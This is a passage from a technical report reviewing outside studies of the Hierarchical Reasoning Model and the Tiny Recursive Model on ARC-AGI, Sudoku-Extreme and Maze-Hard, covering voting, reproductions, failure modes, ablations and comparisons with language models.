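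Roye-Azar and colleagues also measured the effect of voting. TRM solved 40.00% of the tasks with a majority vote over 1,000 augmented versions of each input, and 29.25% with one pass over the original input, a difference of 10.75 points. This seems to conflict with ARC Prize's finding that augmentation at test time has little effect on HRM. However, ARC Prize studied a different network, allowed two attempts per task and reduced the number of votes, whereas Roye-Azar and colleagues allowed one attempt and removed voting entirely. Both results could hold if a modest number of votes gives most of the gain.

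The two studies agree on the value of repetition at test time. TRM reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after its last, with the vote used at every step. Running it for more steps than in training changed nothing. Roye-Azar and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one trained network and to ARC-AGI-1, and leave open whether repetition matters more for Sudoku or mazes.

Another result suggests that test-time training can reach HRM's level without HRM's architecture. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that produces its output one token at a time. It trains from scratch on the public training and evaluation tasks, without seeing the test answers, and learns a vector for each puzzle. After an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. There is no semi-private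 score to compare with HRM's 32%, but on the public tasks it did slightly better than HRM, at a tiny fraction of the $148.50 cost of HRM's verification run.

### Language models since then

Sapient compared HRM with language models from early 2025, and later language models have nearly solved both versions of the benchmark. The November 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no costs. The most recent cost figures are for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from earlier in 2026, and come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores and costs for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as of February 2026.

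| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (August 2025) | 32% | $1.48 | 2% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | $7.17 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | – | 93.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 98.5% | – | 94.2% | – |
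| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5% | – | 95.8% | – |

The November scores appear to be for the semi-private sets. The same list gives scores of 97.5% and 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) identifies both as semi-private results.

At low effort, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.2% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at the same cost per task as HRM, which solved 2%. However, HRM's cost includes all of its training, while Claude's leaves out the large cost of training the model.

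Systems that run offline on limited hardware have improved just as sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the annual ARC Prize competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. These systems need not be as small as HRM. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard using a 176-billion-parameter language model compressed to run on four graphics cards.

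Frieder's system also represents rules differently from HRM. Its agents write, test and revise explicit programs that turn one grid into another. HRM produces the output grid directly, and the rule it has learned stays implicit in its weights. ARC Prize suspected in 2025 that this would keep HRM's method from generalising.

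## Outside tests of the Sudoku and maze results

Other people running Sapient's code have reproduced HRM's Sudoku scores. An individual Hugging Face user reports 53% on the model page *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints*, which is within the normal variation between runs on Sudoku-Extreme. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), ran Sapient's released checkpoint on the whole test set and got 55.08%, against the HRM paper's 55.0%.

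Sapient released no checkpoint for the full-data runs behind the words "nearly perfect", so a repeat of those is more informative. Another individual, whose user name is bnsh, trained HRM on Sudoku-Extreme-Full for nine days on one card and posted the results on the model page *HRM Checkpoint*:

| Segments | Solved | Unsolved, of 422,786 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.97% | 160,780 |
| 2 | 88.46% | 48,790 |
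| 4 | 94.53% | 23,111 |
| 8 | 97.30% | 11,399 |
| 16 | 98.71% | 5,460 |
| 64 | 99.70% | 1,263 |
| 1,024 | 99.96% | 167 |

This supports "nearly perfect" for Sudoku, provided that HRM trains on 3.8 million puzzles. The method slightly inflates the scores of longer runs, because bnsh set each puzzle aside once HRM had solved it, so a puzzle still counts as solved even if HRM would later have changed its answer to a wrong one. The effect is probably small on hard puzzles, because HRM rarely changes a correct answer there.

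### Failures on nearly finished puzzles

On very easy puzzles, HRM often abandons a correct answer. Ren and Liu reported this in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, posted in January 2026. They took completed grids, blanked out one row or even one cell, and gave them to an HRM trained on Sudoku-Extreme. It kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles, HRM had the solution after two segments and then changed it to a wrong one. More rarely, it failed in every segment even though only one cell was blank. Nothing in the design makes HRM copy the given digits, so it can overwrite the clues.

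The result counts against the fixed-point assumption behind HRM's one-step gradient. On the hard test puzzles, however, the answer stayed the same after HRM had found it. Ren and Liu attribute the difference to the training data, which contains extremely hard puzzles and their solutions but nothing in between. The puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme have about 56 empty cells on average, according to Karasawa and Ichikawa, so a grid with one empty cell is unlike anything HRM trained on. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how HRM solves hard puzzles, though it is much better evidence that HRM has not learned the rules of Sudoku in a form that works on any grid.

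For each training puzzle, Ren and Liu added an easier copy with some of the missing digits filled in. This eliminated the failures on very easy puzzles and raised the score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

HRM can take a while to settle even when it is near the solution of a puzzle. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found that its hidden state spirals towards a fixed point, and that the slowest part of this rotation delays the rest. So even if a fixed point exists, HRM may not have reached it when training treats it as reached.

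### Sudden solutions and wrong resting states

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one segment to the next. But Ren and Liu found that in individual puzzles the error drops quickly to a fairly low level, stays there for many segments, and then falls almost instantly to zero. The average looks smooth because the drops come at different times in different puzzles.

They also traced the path of the hidden state. On some puzzles it reached the solution within a few segments, and on others it stayed near one point before jumping to the solution. When HRM failed, the state either wandered or settled at a point that gave a wrong grid. In one example, the state could settle at either a correct point or a wrong one. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when the state started nearer the correct point, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many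 segments or for good.

To see why a wrong grid might hold HRM in place, Ren and Liu counted its rule violations:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max\big(0,\ \text{count}(d,u)-1\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. A valid grid scores zero. In the example, violations rose slightly as HRM moved from the wrong resting state to the correct one, then fell to zero. A method that only ever reduces violations would get stuck in the wrong state. Ren and Liu consider it premature to claim that HRM works by minimising this quantity.

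### Many attempts at each puzzle

If HRM fails because it gets stuck, a different starting point might help. Ren and Liu tried this in two ways without changing the architecture. They made nine versions of each puzzle by relabelling the digits, and they used ten checkpoints from the same training run. They discarded attempts that HRM's stopping rule never halted and took the most common answer among the rest.

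| Method | Trained without easier puzzles | Trained with easier puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The gain from relabelling is surprising because HRM had trained on relabelled puzzles and might have been expected to treat them all alike. The 96.9% score took roughly a hundred attempts per puzzle, so it is not comparable with a single-attempt score.

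An independent repeat, reported on the page *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints*, solved 90.5% of a sample of 1,000 puzzles. The standard error is about one percentage point, so chance in the selection of puzzles cannot explain the shortfall, which the page attributes to training on one graphics card instead of several. The best single checkpoint scored only 54.2%, barely above the 53% reached without easier training puzzles. The separate benefit of those easier puzzles is therefore less certain than the benefit of many attempts, which is well supported.

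On Maze-Hard, Ren and Liu raised HRM's score from 74.5% to 93.3%. Most of the gain came from using ten checkpoints, which alone raised the score to 92.1%. Swapping the start and the goal, their equivalent of relabelling, raised it only to 76.7%. HRM usually solved a maze in the first few segments or not at all. Most failures came from instability, and wrong resting states were rarer than in Sudoku.

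### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be guessing instead of reasoning. They argue that its segments do not build up an answer gradually, and that extra attempts help it more than they would help a careful reasoner.

HRM's guesses cannot be blind, since there are about $10^{53}$ ways to fill 56 empty cells with digits. The version that bnsh trained on the full set solved 62% of the puzzles in its first segment. Sudden success is also compatible with reasoning, because a person can be stuck on a Sudoku for a long time until one deduction makes the rest solvable. Repeated attempts are not a good test of reasoning either, because taking the most common of several answers is a standard way to improve language models that write out their reasoning.

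The relabelling result also shows that HRM's attempts at different versions of the same puzzle are far from independent. If each relabelled version had an independent 55% chance of success, all nine would fail on fewer than one puzzle in a thousand. The vote still missed 26.8% of puzzles, so HRM fails on most versions of some puzzles.

In September 2026, Rodrigues and Kang described HRM's method as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They altered the hidden states of Sapient's checkpoints to see what each state contributed. When they replaced the slow state with one from a different Sudoku, the share of correct cells fell by more than 60 points from the fifth segment on, and the output shifted towards the other puzzle's clues. The slow state evidently holds a draft of the solution. Freezing it early caused a drop of about 9 points, and freezing it later caused a smaller drop.

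That pattern fits gradual refinement, but these figures are averages over many puzzles, which can hide sudden jumps in individual puzzles. The evidence for "constraint-aware" is also limited. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple classifiers to detect from the hidden state whether a digit was repeated in its row, column or block. The classifiers' accuracy rose from about 74% in the first segment to 88% in the last. But erasing the directions in the hidden state that the classifiers relied on changed HRM's answers no more than erasing random directions did. The hidden state therefore contains information about broken rules, but this experiment gives no sign that HRM uses it in that form.

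They also followed the hidden state on 200 puzzles. The updates shrank to almost nothing on the 93 puzzles that HRM solved, but the state kept oscillating on the 107 it failed. Rodrigues and Kang connect this oscillation with Ren and Liu's wrong resting states, though it looks more like the failures in which HRM wandered. Karasawa and Ichikawa saw similar behaviour on another set of puzzles, in two failures whose number of correct cells moved between 46 and 63 throughout the 16 segments.

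On most puzzles, HRM makes informed attempts and refines them, so "guessing" is too strong a word. But unlike an ordinary Sudoku program, it has no dependable way to detect a bad attempt and backtrack. Ren and Liu's findings are most convincing as an account of that weakness.

### Whether HRM needs two modules

Rodrigues and Kang trained four other networks of similar size on the augmented Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and tested them on 500 held-out puzzles. A recurrent Transformer with a single hidden state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. A second single-state design solved 48.4%. The other two networks, which did not repeatedly revise their answers, solved almost none.

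The narrow win over HRM is weak evidence that the recurrent Transformer is better. Rodrigues and Kang chose the Transformer's best checkpoint by its score on the same 500 puzzles, and its other checkpoints scored between 25.4% and 34.4%. For HRM, they used the checkpoint Sapient had released. The experiment still shows that a network can match HRM on Sudoku without two modules, though perhaps less reliably.

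Ge and colleagues reached the same view by removing the slow module and doubling the fast one to eight layers. This version matched or slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. ARC Prize had also found only a small benefit from the two-module design on ARC-AGI-1.

The roles of the two modules change with the task. The slow state carries the draft solution in Sudoku, but Rodrigues and Kang found that in mazes the intermediate path is mainly in the fast state. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. These results are hard to reconcile with a general division between slow planning and fast detailed work.

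### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, published TRM, which replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. TRM keeps two hidden states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate work. The network updates the intermediate state six times and then updates the answer. It runs this cycle three times per segment.

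TRM also drops the one-step gradient. Its training traces the error back through all seven updates of the last round, so it doesn't have to assume a fixed point. TRM learns when to halt but has no separate value for continuing, which removes the need for HRM's extra forward pass in training. Jolicoeur-Martineau added a running average of the weights to prevent the sudden collapses that occur with HRM on small data sets. For Sudoku, she also replaced attention, the Transformer's way of passing information between cells, with a simpler layer that suits small grids.

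She then changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Version of TRM | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full version | 87.4% |
| With HRM's halting method | 86.1% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| No averaging of weights | 79.9% |
| Four layers, fewer updates | 79.5% |
| With attention | 74.7% |
| As few updates as HRM | 73.7% |
| One hidden state | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |

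The gradient method has by far the largest effect on TRM's score. With HRM's gradient shortcut, TRM loses almost all of its lead over HRM's score of 55.0%. Adding a second network also lowers TRM's score. So does removing the second state, which seems to contradict the studies that found a single state sufficient.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda suggest how to reconcile these results. Their plain single-state version solved over 99% of the training puzzles but at most 57.4% of the test puzzles at the end of training. They then let parts of the state change at different speeds and read the answer only from the slow parts. This version scored 3.8 points higher than their own repeat of TRM, which scored 88.3%. A slowly changing memory may therefore help mainly by preventing overfitting, and it doesn't require a second module or a second state.

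TRM's best scores come from two variants:

| Test | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public | 40.3% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

The version with attention beats HRM on all four tests with about a quarter of the parameters, but not all of the difference is due to the design. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on rotated and mirrored mazes, while Sapient did not augment its mazes. She also found that HRM reached 62.3% on Sudoku-Extreme with more updates per segment, so Sapient's settings were not the best available.

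Small networks have since scored higher. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.999% on Sudoku-Extreme with 800,000 parameters and the same 1,000 training puzzles. Its network keeps an explicit list of the digits still possible in each cell, eliminates candidates, and tries one of those left when it can deduce nothing more. If the network detects a contradiction, the program starts again. This is a form of systematic search, which HRM lacks.

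### Mazes with several correct answers

Sapient's code accepts only the stored path for each maze, so HRM gets no credit for a different route of the same length. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports that a standard search reproduces every stored path if it always tries directions in the order down, left, right, up. The paper shows a maze with two different 111-step solutions, only one of which the code accepts. A network must therefore learn an arbitrary preference between routes of equal length as well as how to find them.

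The rule also complicates augmentation, because rotating a maze and its stored path leaves the path correct but turns "down first" into a preference for another direction. A network trained on all eight orientations, as TRM was, is therefore trained on paths that follow conflicting preferences. Swapping the start and goal may cause the same problem, which could be why it helped so little in Ren and Liu's experiment.

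*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), a follow-up to TRM, gives TRM's score as 83.8% when its path must match the stored one and 90.8% when any shortest path counts. For HRM there is only an indirect estimate. Rodrigues and Kang found that Sapient's maze checkpoint drew a valid path, one that joined start and goal without branching or crossing a wall, in 92.4% of 1,000 test mazes. Some of those paths may have been longer than necessary, so if the checkpoint matches the published score of 74.5%, HRM finds a shortest path in between 74.5% and 92.4% of mazes.

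### Language models on Sudoku since 2025

Karasawa and Ichikawa compared HRM with later language models on 100 Sudoku-Bench puzzles that use the ordinary rules. The language models could not run code or use other tools. In one condition they had to give the whole grid at once, and in the other they placed one digit per turn, with prompts to reason step by step.

| System | Whole grid | One digit at a time |
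|---|---|---|
| HRM | 98% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% |

When playing one digit per turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed an average of 4.87 digits correctly before making a mistake or stopping. HRM solved 98% of the puzzles, which is impressive for puzzles from a new source, but they were easier for it than Sudoku-Extreme. It used an average of 3.3 segments on the puzzles it solved, compared with 5.6 in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme.

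The token limit is a problem here, as it was in Sapient's comparison. Karasawa and Ichikawa capped output at 8,192 tokens, and Gemini reached the cap on most puzzles in the whole-grid condition. It scored zero in that run, and its 2% comes from a second run without the cap. They mention turning on a thinking mode only for Gemini, so the Claude models may have had little chance to reason before giving a whole grid.

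These results suggest that language models from 2025 were still poor at Sudoku without tools, but do not confirm Sapient's scores of zero. The puzzles and models were different, and for Sudoku-Extreme, Karasawa and Ichikawa copied the zeros from Sapient's paper, as Jolicoeur-Martineau did. The zeros therefore still come only from Sapient's own tests of early-2025 models. They are a poor guide to the language models of late 2026, which do far better on ARC-AGI-2. Whether those newer models can solve Sudoku-Extreme or Maze-Hard without tools is still unknown.
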